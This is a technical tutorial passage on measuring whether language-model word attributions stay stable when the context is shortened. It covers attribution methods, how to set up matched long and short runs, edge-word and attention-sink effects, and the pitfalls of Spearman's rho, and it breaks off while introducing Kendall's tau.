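# Do the words a language model treats as important stay the same when its context is shortened? Measuring robustness with rank correlation and top-mass overlap

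## What word attributions are and why context length can change them

A language model predicts text from the text that comes before it. An attribution method estimates how much each of those earlier words contributed to a particular prediction and gives each word a score. Researchers use these scores to check whether a model took an answer from the right sentence of a document, to trace errors, and to study which kinds of words models rely on.

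Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, a report of an American football game and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. The model answered 21 yards, and added that he had made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. The 27-yard kick appears in the report's account of the first quarter, and the other two in its account of the second. Suppose an attribution method gives all three distances high scores, and we then delete the account of the first quarter. The correct answer is still 21 yards and the sentence containing it has not changed, but "21" may lose its high score or even rank below the words beside it, and we could not detect this by analysing only the full report.

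Context length here means the number of words of preceding text that the model receives. Testing whether it changes the attributions requires running the same analysis twice, once with the full context (the long run) and once with a shortened one (the short run), and comparing the scores of the words that appear in both (the shared words).

An attribution score measures how much one input word contributed to a chosen model output. That output, called the attribution target, must be a single quantity. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of a fixed response, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the response's successive pieces. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) compares two targets. For next-word prediction (NWP), the target is the cross-entropy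 loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually followed. For brain alignment (BA), meaning how well a model's internal representations predict recorded brain activity for the same text, the target is the mean squared error between predicted and recorded activity.

The meaning of a score's sign depends on the target. A positive score means that the word made the response more likely if the target is a log-probability, but that it made the prediction worse if the target is a loss. Two runs should therefore be compared using the same target and sign convention.

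### Four ways to compute the scores

Models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. The simplest method in common use, gradient × input, takes the slope of the target F with respect to each of those numbers and multiplies it by the number itself:

GxI(xᵢ) = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ · xᵢ

In a linear model, the product of input i and its gradient is exactly what that input adds to the output. Neural networks are not linear, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how the method can fail with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the whole output is due to it.

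Their own method, integrated gradients, repairs this by measuring the slope at many points instead of one. It starts from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information (for text, usually embeddings made up entirely of zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the slopes on the way:

IG(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. This illustrates a general property called completeness, which means that the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the target on the real input and on the baseline. In practice, a sum over a few dozen steps replaces the integral, and Proietti and colleagues used 20 steps.

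SmoothGrad deals with a different trouble. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the slopes in an image classifier fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical to a person, so that the slope at any one point is partly an accident. They add random noise to the input, compute the scores, repeat this n times and average:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ A(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

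A can be any gradient-based method. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. Proietti and colleagues applied the procedure to integrated gradients on language models but could use only five samples.

Word removal measures a word's importance by deleting it, running the model again and recording how much the target changes. It needs no gradients. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) scores words this way, using the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. A negative score means that the model did better without the word. In the favourable review line "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", the word "bonehead" scored −0.82 with one of the paper's sentiment classifiers. The method is easy to defend because it measures an actual effect, but it needs one pass through the model per deletion,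 or 640 passes for a context of 640 words. It can also miss words that carry the same information, because deleting either one alone changes little.

Liang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They mask all the words under study at once and measure the resulting change in log-probability. They then use a modified backward pass to divide that change among the words, so the scores again add up to a measured quantity.

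Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every local additive method rests on assumptions about what a word's absence means and what to compare the input with. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods, applied to the same predictions, gave rankings with a median correlation below 0.5. Because methods can disagree this much on the same input, changing the method along with the context length would make it impossible to tell which one had changed the scores. The method, the baseline and the number of steps therefore have to stay the same in the long and short runs.

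### From token scores to word scores

Gradient methods return a score for every number in every token's embedding. Adding these up within a token gives a token score, but a word may consist of several tokens. *Inseq* (2023), a software toolkit for attribution, gives the example of "Explanation", which is split into "Expl" and "anation". Its documentation describes merging token scores into word scores as a fundamental but often overlooked step.

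The usual rule is to sum a word's token scores. Proietti and colleagues do so because summing preserves completeness, meaning that the word scores still add up to F(x) − F(x′). *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) gives the same reason for summing SHAP values, another kind of additive score. *More Than Words* (2021) averages token scores instead. If the three tokens of "ailments" score 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the sum is 0.2, the average is about 0.07, and a rule that keeps the token score of largest magnitude gives 0.3. Summing tends to favour words with many tokens, which are often rare words and names, but averaged scores need not add up to F(x) − F(x′). The sum is the better default for comparing context lengths, mostly because the total matters in that comparison.

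### Why the scores can move

The simplest reason a shorter context can change word attributions is that the model loses information it was using. This may also change how much the remaining words matter. Liang and colleagues discuss a passage that mentions both William Shakespeare, a playwright, and William Walton, a composer, where the phrase "the author of the play" shows which of the two the question is about. If a shorter context left Walton out, there would be only one candidate, and the phrase would be much less useful for identifying him. Its score could drop even though the phrase is still there and the answer is the same.

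Shortening the context also changes how close words are to its edges. Models often concentrate attribution on edge words, the words at the very start or end of the context. For NWP, Proietti and colleagues found a sharp peak on the most recent words and a smaller one at the beginning, in most of the models they examined. The word 78th from the end of a 640-word context is word number 563, far from either edge. In an 80-word context, the same word is third, and it may score high for that reason alone. The last few words stay the same distance from the end, so their scores should be steadier. Why attribution concentrates at the edges is unsettled. Proietti and colleagues mention both the way architectures encode position and patterns in human writing that models learn in training. If the architectural explanation is right, part of an edge word's score doesn't depend on which word it is.

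The last reason is that a complete method divides a fixed total among the words in each run, and the short run has fewer words. Suppose the log-probability of the response is −1.0 with the full text and −9.0 with the baseline, so 640 words share a total of 8.0. In the short run the two figures might be −1.5 and −8.5, so 80 words share 7.0, and the average score per word is seven times as high. The totals differ because both the input and the baseline are shorter. Raw scores from the two runs are therefore not on the same scale, and it makes more sense to compare rankings or shares of the total, which don't change if the score of every word that appears in both runs grows by the same factor.

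But the growth need not be even. Most language models use attention, in which each position draws on earlier positions with weights that sum to one. Each layer contains many attention heads that do this separately. If a head put 90% of its weight on words that the cut removes, and nothing else changes, the weights on its remaining words go up tenfold, while a head that put only 10% there sees an increase of about 11%. Words whose influence comes mainly through the first head therefore gain far more than words whose influence comes mainly through the second. The order of the shared words can change as a result, even if the model has gained or lost no information about those words in particular.

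### What it means for a finding to survive

"The result holds with a shorter context" can mean that the same words are rated as important, that the words rank in the same order, or that the same general pattern appears, such as recent words mattering most. These claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true without the others.

If six shared words score 50, 30, 8, 6, 4 and 2 with the long context and 50, 30, 2, 4, 6 and 8 with the short context, the same two words carry 80% of the total both times, but the other four reverse their order. Conversely, if the top three of 80 shared words trade places with the next three and the rest stay put, the ordering is almost intact, yet the three most important words are all different. A general pattern can hold even when both kinds of agreement fail. If the important words in each run all lie among the last dozen, "recent words matter most"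 is true of both runs, even if the important words differ. Patterns are also usually averages over hundreds of contexts, and an average can look stable when the individual contexts do not. Proietti and colleagues repeated their 640-word analysis with 80-word contexts and found a split of this kind in one of their two tasks.

The right test depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model relied on the word "21", the same words must rank highest when the context is shortened. A broader claim, such as that the model relies on recent text, can hold even when individual words match poorly, as long as the overall pattern remains.

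### Where the two measures come from

The practice of reporting a rank correlation together with an overlap of top features comes from research on images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered pictures too slightly for a person to notice, kept only alterations that left the classifier's label the same, and measured how the pixels' importance scores changed. They used Spearman's rank correlation because attribution methods rank all the features, and the intersection of the top k features because often only the most important ones matter. On 512 ImageNet pictures, even random noise at their largest setting reduced the average overlap among the top 1,000 pixels to less than 30%. Deliberately chosen alterations had a larger effect, and integrated gradients was the most robust of the methods they compared.

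Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, applied the same two measures to text. Their algorithm swaps words for near-synonyms, searching for the swaps that change the attribution scores most while keeping the predicted label. They tested DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on sentences from film reviews. Under integrated gradients, the average rank correlation between the original and new scores was 0.65 with up to 10% of the words swapped and 0.31 with 40 to 50% swapped. The overlap between the top halves of the two word lists fell from 0.77 to 0.60, which is only 0.10 above the average overlap between two random halves of a sentence. Sinha and colleagues also set negative correlations to zero before averaging, which can only raise the reported correlations.

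These studies supply the measures, but their results are a poor guide to what a context cut should do. An adversarial perturbation is small and is designed to disrupt the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. Every pixel or word has a counterpart at the same position in the altered input. Going from 640 words to 80 removes seven-eighths of the text. The cut isn't designed to disrupt the explanation, but the model's output is free to change, and only the shared words have counterparts. Low agreement is disturbing after an invisible change to a picture, but it may be appropriate after a cut of this size because the model may really be using the remaining words differently. Ghorbani and colleagues made a related point about their own results, which is that the scores can correctly describe the network's sensitivity at both inputs, in which case the fragility belongs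 to the network and not to the method.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, go further and argue that two inputs should count as similar only if the model's outputs for them are also close. Small input differences don't guarantee this. In one of their image tests, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the classifier mislabel about half the copies. Their full definition, designed for images, also limits the distance between the two inputs, which has no obvious meaning for texts of different lengths, but the condition on the output still applies. If deleting the first quarter takes the log-probability of "21 yards" from −0.1 to −3, we should expect the attribution scores to change. If the scores change when the log-probability hardly moves, the change needs another explanation.

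## Setting up the long run and the short run

If the word ranking changes between the long run and the short run, a mistake in the set-up may be the cause. The two runs should differ only in context length, but a different target, a different split into tokens, or a different set of words that can receive a score can also reorder the words. The following procedure keeps the runs comparable.

1. Fix the attribution target. Choose the exact quantity, such as the log-probability of "21 yards", and use it in both runs. If the model writes a different answer with the short context, keep scoring the original answer.
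2. Cut words from the start only, so that the remaining words stay at the same distance from the target. If the prompt also contains instructions or a question, leave those alone and shorten only the document.
3. Compute scores for all the words in both runs, using the same method and settings, and add up token scores into word scores.
4. Match words by their place in the original text. When we cut a 640-word context to 80 words, word 561 of the long run becomes word 1 of the short run, word 562 becomes word 2, and so on. Matching by spelling would mix up the many occurrences of "the".
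5. Discard the long run's scores for the words that the short run lacks, which leaves the shared words.
6. Treat signs the same way in both runs. Either take absolute values, or keep the positive scores and set the negative ones to zero.
7. Rescale the shared words' scores so that they add up to the same total in each run, for example 100.

The table shows this with an invented example in which letters stand for words. The long run has 16 words, and the short run keeps the last eight.

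| Word | Place in the text | Long run | Long run, shared words rescaled to 100 | Short run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 20 | – | – |
| Q | 2 | 10 | – | – |
| R | 3 | 7 | – | – |
| S | 4 | 6 | – | – |
| T | 5 | 3 | – | – |
| U | 6 | 2 | – | – |
| V | 7 | 1 | – | – |
| W | 8 | 1 | – | – |
| A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 11 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 24 | 20 |
| E | 13 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
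| F | 14 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| G | 15 | 8 | 16 | 15 |
| H | 16 | 15 | 30 | 35 |

The eight earlier words account for half of the long run's total, so rescaling doubles the scores of the other eight. D's share of the shared words' total falls from 24% to 20%, although without rescaling its score would appear to rise from 12 to 20. The share of A, the new edge word, rises from 2% to 12%. This moves A from last place to fourth, while the other seven words keep their order.

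We have to rescale the long run's scores after removing the earlier words, because before that they already add up to 100 and rescaling would do nothing. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, but it matters when we compare individual words or average scores over many contexts whose totals differ. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, similarly scales each set of scores to add up to one when comparing attribution methods.

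### Positive and negative scores

Suppose three words score 6, −5 and 1. The total is 2, so dividing by it would give the first word a share of 300%. With absolute values the shares are 50%, 42% and 8%. With positive scores only, they are 86%, 0% and 14%.

We can use absolute values to find which words affected the target at all, or keep only the positive scores to find which words supported the answer. If the target is a loss, we need to flip the signs before keeping the positive scores, or we would be comparing the words that hurt the prediction.

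Taking absolute values can hide a reversal, because a word that scores 5 in the long run and −5 in the short run looks perfectly stable. It helps to count how many shared words change sign. Keeping only positive scores exposes the reversal, but it also sets every negative score to zero, which creates ties in the ranking. With either rule, token scores should be added up before the rule is applied. For "ailments", the earlier example, taking absolute values first would give 0.6 instead of 0.2.

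### Keeping the target the same

If the target changes, the scores measure something different. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) keep the target fixed in *AttriBoT*. When they delete parts of a context, they measure how much less likely the response that the model gave with the full context becomes. If the target is a word with several tokens, we also need a rule for combining them. Proietti and colleagues feed the model the word's actual tokens one at a time and average the loss.

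In many vocabularies, a space is part of the token that follows it, so the probability of "foot" includes cases in which the word turns out to be "football". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities computed in the usual way can therefore add up to more than 1. When we compare context lengths, treating both runs the same way matters more than whether we correct for this.

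Small differences in the target can have large effects. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until we specify five things: the quantity they explain, what is held constant, the output in question, the process that generates it, and which inputs can receive a score. Nguyen calls this specification a contract and tests what happens when one part of it changes. The main tests use integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small language model, and 120 questions from a public dataset.

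One test compares three versions of the target for the same output token: its logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability), its probability and its log-probability. All three put the candidate output tokens in the same order, but they rank the words of the prompt quite differently. The average Spearman correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between probability and log-probability. The overlap between the five highest-scoring prompt tokens ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. A token's probability depends on its rivals' logits as well as its own, so a prompt word that mainly boosts a rival affects the token's probability but not its logit. Someone who used logits for the long run and log-probabilities for the short run could find a correlation of about 0.57 even if the context length made no difference.

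### Which words can receive a score

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens can receive a score for the prediction of "noir", much of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", which the model has just written. If only the prompt can receive scores, "black" gets the highest one. Both attributions are correct, but only the second shows which part of the prompt mattered.

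Across the 120 questions, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the absolute attribution, slightly more than the question's 25%. The system prompt, which contains general instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens that mark the parts of a chat. When Nguyen made the model's own output ineligible for attribution, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and the top five tokens overlapped by 0.56.

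If the target is a later part of a response, it is better to leave the response's earlier words out of the comparison. They appear in both runs and may score highly in both, which would raise the agreement for reasons unrelated to the document. The scores of formatting tokens should be left out for the same reason, but the tokens themselves should stay in the input of both runs.

The procedure above scores all 640 words in the long run and then discards the scores of the first 560, so attribution is divided among 640 words in the long run and 80 in the short run. We can instead make the first 560 words ineligible for attribution from the start. With integrated gradients, this means using their real embeddings in the baseline too, so that they are present all along the path and get scores of zero. A second long run, with all 640 words present but only the last 80 eligible, would show how much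 of the disagreement comes from eligibility and how much from the missing text.

### Baseline, tokens and trained components

Both runs should set the baseline by the same rule, such as zeros for every eligible word and real embeddings for everything else. Integrated gradients should also use enough steps for the scores to add up to roughly the right total. This can be difficult with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, because the selection can change abruptly along the path from baseline to input. Over 60 questions, Nguyen found that the scores missed the total by a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Even these scores ranked tokens better than chance for most targets. Freezing the selection made for the real input reduced the gap at 200 steps to 17%, but freezing it in only one of the two runs would add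 a difference unrelated to context.

Shortening the text can change its tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer treats a space as part of the following token, so it encodes a word differently at the beginning of a text, according to Hugging Face's documentation. The first word the two runs share may become a different token, or several, and its score may change as a result. Hugging Face's software has an option that adds the missing space, but *BPE tokenizers and spaces before words*, a discussion on the company's forum, mentions slightly lower performance with this option. It is simpler to tokenise the full text once and then cut the list of tokens at the start of a word.

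Starting in the middle of a document is usually not a problem in itself. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2022) points out that developers typically join all their training documents and split the result into chunks of fixed length, so the models have seen many texts that begin at an arbitrary point. Models trained in another way may need some fine-tuning first.

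Finally, some targets depend on a component trained on top of the language model, such as a classifier or a predictor of brain activity. If we refit that component on short contexts, the test mixes a change of context with a change of component, a problem that also affects the brain model in the main published test. Fitting the component once, on long contexts, avoids this, but the component may then work poorly on short contexts because it was not trained on the representations they produce. If there is enough computing power, the best solution is to do the short run both ways. If the two versions disagree, at least part of the change comes from the refitting.

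### The edge-word problem

In the example, A has eight words before it in the long run and none in the short run, so its score may have risen only because it now comes first. Proietti and colleagues found something similar. Their 80-word contexts had a small peak in NWP attribution 75 to 80 words from the end, which is the start of an 80-word context but well inside a 640-word one.

Part of the reason may be that the first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so in most language models it can attend only to itself. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found that Llama models can recognise the first position because no other token's information gets mixed in. Within two blocks of layers, the models give that position a very large representation, which points in almost the same direction whatever the token is. Attention heads in later layers then send much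 of their attention to that position, making it what researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that Llama 3.1 405B gave the first token almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt.

Attention and attribution are different. Barbero and colleagues argue that heads attend to the first token largely when they have nothing useful to contribute, because doing so changes the other tokens very little. But sinks can also attract attribution. In Nguyen's experiment, much of the 36% of attribution that went to formatting tokens went to the one at the very start.

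That token is a special marker that goes at the beginning of every text in many models. If the model uses one, both runs should include it, so that the marker occupies the first position instead of A. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first position, and removing it afterwards raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models differ in how much they depend on it. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, the sink re-formed on the first ordinary token within two layers in Llama models but almost disappeared in Mistral-7B. Other models, such as Qwen, have no such marker, so the first word itself is likely to become the sink.

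Even with the marker, A has lost the words that came before it, and the short context may begin in the middle of a sentence. The easiest remedy is to leave the first few shared words out of the comparison, which in the example means dropping A and rescaling the scores of the other seven. In an 80-word context, a peak as wide as the one Proietti and colleagues found would mean dropping five or six words. It is best to choose the number before looking at the scores. It is also best to report the results with and without those words, because a word at the edge can be important for reasons other than its position.

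### Padding the short context

The other remedy is to replace the deleted words with filler, which keeps A away from the edge and every shared word in its original position. Position matters particularly for models like GPT-2, which Hugging Face notes uses absolute position embeddings. Each position in such a model has its own embedding, so deleting words without adding filler slightly changes the input for all 80 shared words.

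The choice of filler matters. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small models for the code. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of the questions correctly, even at 32,000 tokens. When it was similar sentences about codes, some of them giving the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Filler for a football report should therefore not contain other football scores.

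Blank space can do more harm as filler than ordinary text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted 25,000 spaces into a trivial algebra problem, and the model, which had solved it before, replied that it lacked the information. They saw similar drops in performance when the relevant text came right before the question, where padding at the start would leave it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Liu found that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with blank space. Blank space had no such effect at about 2,000 tokens, so it may not matter for contexts of 640 words, but there is little reason to risk using it.

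Another way to shorten the context is to keep all the words in place but hide some of them from the model's attention. In Liu's retrieval task, hiding the neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did not lower accuracy when it was visible. Liu's explanation is that hiding text leaves long gaps between the positions of the visible words, and such gaps don't occur in training. The gaps in a 640-word context would be much shorter, but visible filler avoids them.

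Padding also has a drawback, because the filler receives attribution. Zhang and colleagues hid a password in irrelevant text and tested seven attribution methods on Llama-2-7B. More than half of the attribution went to the irrelevant text even in the shortest contexts, and the share grew with context length. We therefore have to discard the filler's scores before rescaling, just as we discard those of the earlier words in the long run. We should also try several fillers, since any one of them may affect the answer.

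Dropping edge words takes less compute and adds no new text, so it is the better default. Padding is most useful as an additional run. If the long run agrees with the padded run but not with the plain short run, the disagreement is more likely due mainly to the change in length and position than to the missing information.

### Using more than two lengths

Comparing only one short context with one long context can mislead, because added context affects predictions unevenly. Cífka and Liutkus measured how the predictions of two GPT-2 models and GPT-J changed as they extended the context one token at a time, from 1 to 1,023 tokens. Most changes were gradual, but the few large jumps often came from a single informative word, such as "owl" in a passage where the word to predict was "birds". Whether a short run agrees with a long run may therefore depend on whether the cut falls just before or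 just after such a word.

They also found that most of the improvement in prediction came between 8 and 256 tokens of context, but names continued to benefit from longer contexts. A cut from 640 words to 320 might therefore leave most attributions unchanged and still disrupt those for names.

A reasonable series for a 640-word context is 640, 320, 160 and 80 words, with the comparison always made on the last 80. The three shorter runs total 560 words, so for most methods the whole series takes less than twice as much compute as the long run alone. A gradual decline in agreement suggests that the model draws on text throughout the context, while a sudden drop suggests that it relied on something specific in the words just removed.

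The series also helps us detect the effect of a word being near the start of the text. In the 160-word run, the last 80 words have 80 others in front of them, so none of them is near the start. If agreement with the long run is high at 160 words but drops sharply at 80, the new edge is an obvious possible cause. We can check by moving the cut one word at a time, to 81, 82 and 83 words. If the first word always gets the high score, whichever word it is, the score is due to its position.

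## Agreement in ranking: Spearman's rho

Each shared word has one importance score from the long run and another from the short run. The simplest way to compare the runs is by how they order the words, and Spearman's rho measures how closely the two orders agree. To compute it, we rank the words by score in each run and take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Rho is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Proietti and colleagues computed rho over the last 80 words of their 640-word contexts.

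If no two words in a run have the same score, the correlation simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of shared words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. For the eight shared words of the invented example, the ranks are:

| Word | Rank in the long run | Rank in the short run | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
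| F | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20)/(8 × 63), or about 0.76. A contributes 16 of the 20, and the other 4 come from the words that A pushed down by one place. If we leave A out as an edge word, ρ is 1.

Words with equal scores share the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. If C, B and A all scored zero in the long run, each would get rank 7. The simplified formula is no longer exact with ties, so we have to compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks directly, as standard statistical software does. Keeping only the positive scores creates many ties. Rho works with negative scores, so to find which words supported the answer, it is better to rank the signed scores.

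### What the ranks leave out

Ranks contain no information about the size of the scores. H could score 350 instead of 35 in the short-context run without changing rho, and A would come fourth with any score between 7 and 15. This is convenient when the two runs have different totals, but rho also gives every word equal weight, whether it has 30% of the attribution or 0.3%.

When attribution is concentrated on a few words, as it often is, most of the ranks belong to words that hardly matter. The order of these words may be close to arbitrary, and changes in it can make rho low even when the top words keep their ranks. In the earlier example of six words, the same two carry 80% of the total in both runs, but rho is only 0.43 because the other four reverse their order. The effect can be larger in a longer text. If the top five of 80 words keep their exact ranks and the other 75 are randomly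 reordered, rho averages 0.18.

Rho can also stay high when the top words change, as long as the other words keep roughly the same order, so a high rho is weak evidence that the same few words matter most. In the earlier example, where the top three of 80 words trade places with the next three, rho is 0.9994. If the most important word drops to last place and every other word moves up by one, rho is still 0.93.

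Computing rho for just the top words creates other problems. If we select the top ten from the long run, we miss any words that enter the top ten only in the short run. Rho also has few possible values when there are few words. With three words and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

### Shared zeros

Suppose we take two lists of random positive numbers and set the same half of the entries to zero in both. The remaining numbers are unrelated, but Sundararajan and Taly (2018) found in *A Note About* that rho between two such lists is above 0.8. The zeros tie for the lowest rank in both lists and every other entry ranks above them, so the two rankings agree on many comparisons regardless of how the remaining numbers are ordered.

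For long lists in which a fraction z of the entries are zero in both and the rest are random, the expected value is approximately

ρ ≈ 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

If the same words score zero in both runs and the remaining words are ordered independently, the expected rho is 0.48 when a fifth of the words are shared zeros, 0.86 when half are, and 0.98 when four-fifths are. Shared zeros can keep rho high even when the remaining words reverse their order. If four of eight words score zero in both runs and the other four appear in opposite orders, rho is 0.73.

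Sundararajan and Taly were responding to a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who had replaced the layers of a trained image classifier with random ones, starting from the output. The integrated gradients of the altered network still had a rank correlation of nearly 1 with those of the original, which seemed to show that the method was insensitive to what the network had learned. But the images were handwritten digits whose pixels were nearly 80% black, and the baseline was also a black image. Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to an input that equals its baseline, so the black pixels scored zero in both networks. When Sundararajan and Taly left out these pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random.

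The correlation stayed above zero because integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the distance from the baseline, which is the same for both networks. Random numbers multiplied by the same pixel values had an average correlation of 0.424. This remaining correlation also depends on taking absolute values, as Adebayo and colleagues did. With the signs kept, the correlation dropped to zero, even with the black pixels included.

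In text, exact zeros can come from padding tokens that match the baseline or from words we have made ineligible for attribution. Suppose we make the first 560 words of the long run ineligible, do the same with 560 words of filler in a padded short run, and compute rho over all 640 positions. Rho will be about 0.99 even if the scores of the last 80 words are unrelated between the two runs. We therefore need to remove the ineligible and padding positions before ranking.

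Words that score close to zero have a weaker version of the same effect. If the same 40 of 80 words always make up the bottom half, but the order within each half is random, rho averages 0.75. This agreement is real, since the same words score low in both runs. However, if those 40 words are mostly commas, articles and prepositions, the finding is not very interesting, and it isn't evidence that the order of the other words is stable. To see how much such words affect rho, we can choose a class of words in advance, such as punctuation and function words, and compute rho with and without it. Dropping the lowest-scoring words would be a worse check, because the selection would depend on the scores being compared. Rho can rise in a similar way if both runs score recent words higher.

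Multiplying by the input matters for text too. In models without absolute position embeddings, a word enters the long and short runs with the same embedding. If that embedding has unusually large values, gradient × input and integrated gradients will tend to give the word a large absolute score in both runs, even if the slopes have little in common. The size of this effect depends on how much the embeddings differ in magnitude, so the figure of 0.424 for digits does not apply to words. Keeping the signs of the scores should reduce the effect.

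### Low agreement from noisy scores

A low rho can also mislead. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that, among pairs of attribution processes whose ranks have a covariance of zero or more, the expected rho is lowest, at zero, when the covariance is zero. Purely random scores meet this condition, so no pair in this class has a lower expected rho than random noise.

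Binder and colleagues were concerned about tests like that of Adebayo and colleagues, which favour methods whose results for the original and damaged networks have a low correlation. Noise also lowers this correlation, so such tests reward noisy methods. In Binder and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, gradient-based methods did better on such a test than Guided Backpropagation, whose results look cleaner. Guided Backpropagation did better when they instead blurred the regions that each method had marked as important and measured how far the classifier's output fell.

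In a context-length test, high agreement counts in a method's favour, so noise that lowers agreement makes the method look fragile. If half of the variance in each run's ranks is independent noise, rho can't be expected to exceed about 0.5, even if the underlying order is the same. SmoothGrad with too few samples could produce such noise.

Binder and colleagues conclude that similarity scores can show whether damaging a network affects its explanations, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass the test. Rho has a similar limitation. If rho is lower for one attribution target than for another, the model may use the shared words less consistently for the first target, or the scores for that target may be noisier. We can't tell which without comparing runs at the same context length.

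In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) propose a method for scoring tokens in language models. It combines the paths by which attention carries information to the predicted token, the curvature of the model's output, and the effect of masking each token. They tested the method's sensitivity to noise and its agreement in ranking separately. For the first test, they added small random noise to the token embeddings and recorded how much each score fluctuated. For the second, they rewrote active sentences as passive ones and vice versa, matched the corresponding tokens, and computed rho between the two sets of scores. For example, if "The dog chased the cat" becomes "The cat was chased by the dog", "was" and "by" have no counterparts, so only the other words can be compared.

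In tests with Phi-3-medium on a dataset of questions about short stories, HETA's scores fluctuated least and had the highest rho of the methods compared. Steadier scores allow a higher correlation, which may partly explain the high rho. A method could also do well on the rephrasing test just by ranking "dog" and "cat" above "the" in every sentence. Still, the test is similar in design to a context cut, because both leave some words without counterparts.

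### Negative values and averages

With many contexts, we should compute rho separately for each one and then average. A single ranking of all the words would mix differences between words with differences between contexts. If some contexts have much larger totals than others in both runs, their words will rank high in both, and rho will be high even if the order within each context is random.

An average rho of 0.5 could mean that every context has a rho of about 0.5, or that half of them have a rho of 1 and the other half 0. These are very different findings, so the spread is worth reporting too.

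Negative values of rho should stay in the average. Sinha and colleagues set theirs to zero, arguing that negative correlations make no sense when only differences in rank matter and that they can spuriously lower the average. But unrelated rankings produce negative values about as often as positive ones, and their average is zero only because the two cancel out. If four contexts have values of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, clipping raises the average from 0 to 0.2.

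The bias is larger for short texts, because rho varies more by chance when there are fewer words. For random orders, rho has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). Clipping raises the mean to about 0.4 standard deviations, which is 0.04 for 80 words, 0.09 for 20 and 0.15 for eight. When agreement is high, few values are negative and clipping makes almost no difference. Clipping therefore raises the average most when agreement is worst, which makes the gap between good and bad agreement look smaller than it is.

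Negative values can also expose mistakes. If one run uses a log-probability as its target and the other uses a loss, every score changes sign, which reverses the signed rankings. A rho of −0.9 would make this error obvious, but if negative values were clipped to 0, it would look like ordinary disagreement.

### Kendall's tau and top-weighted measures

Kendall's tau compares the words two at a time. A pair is concordant if both runs put its two words in the same order, and discordant if they don't. With no ties,

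τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

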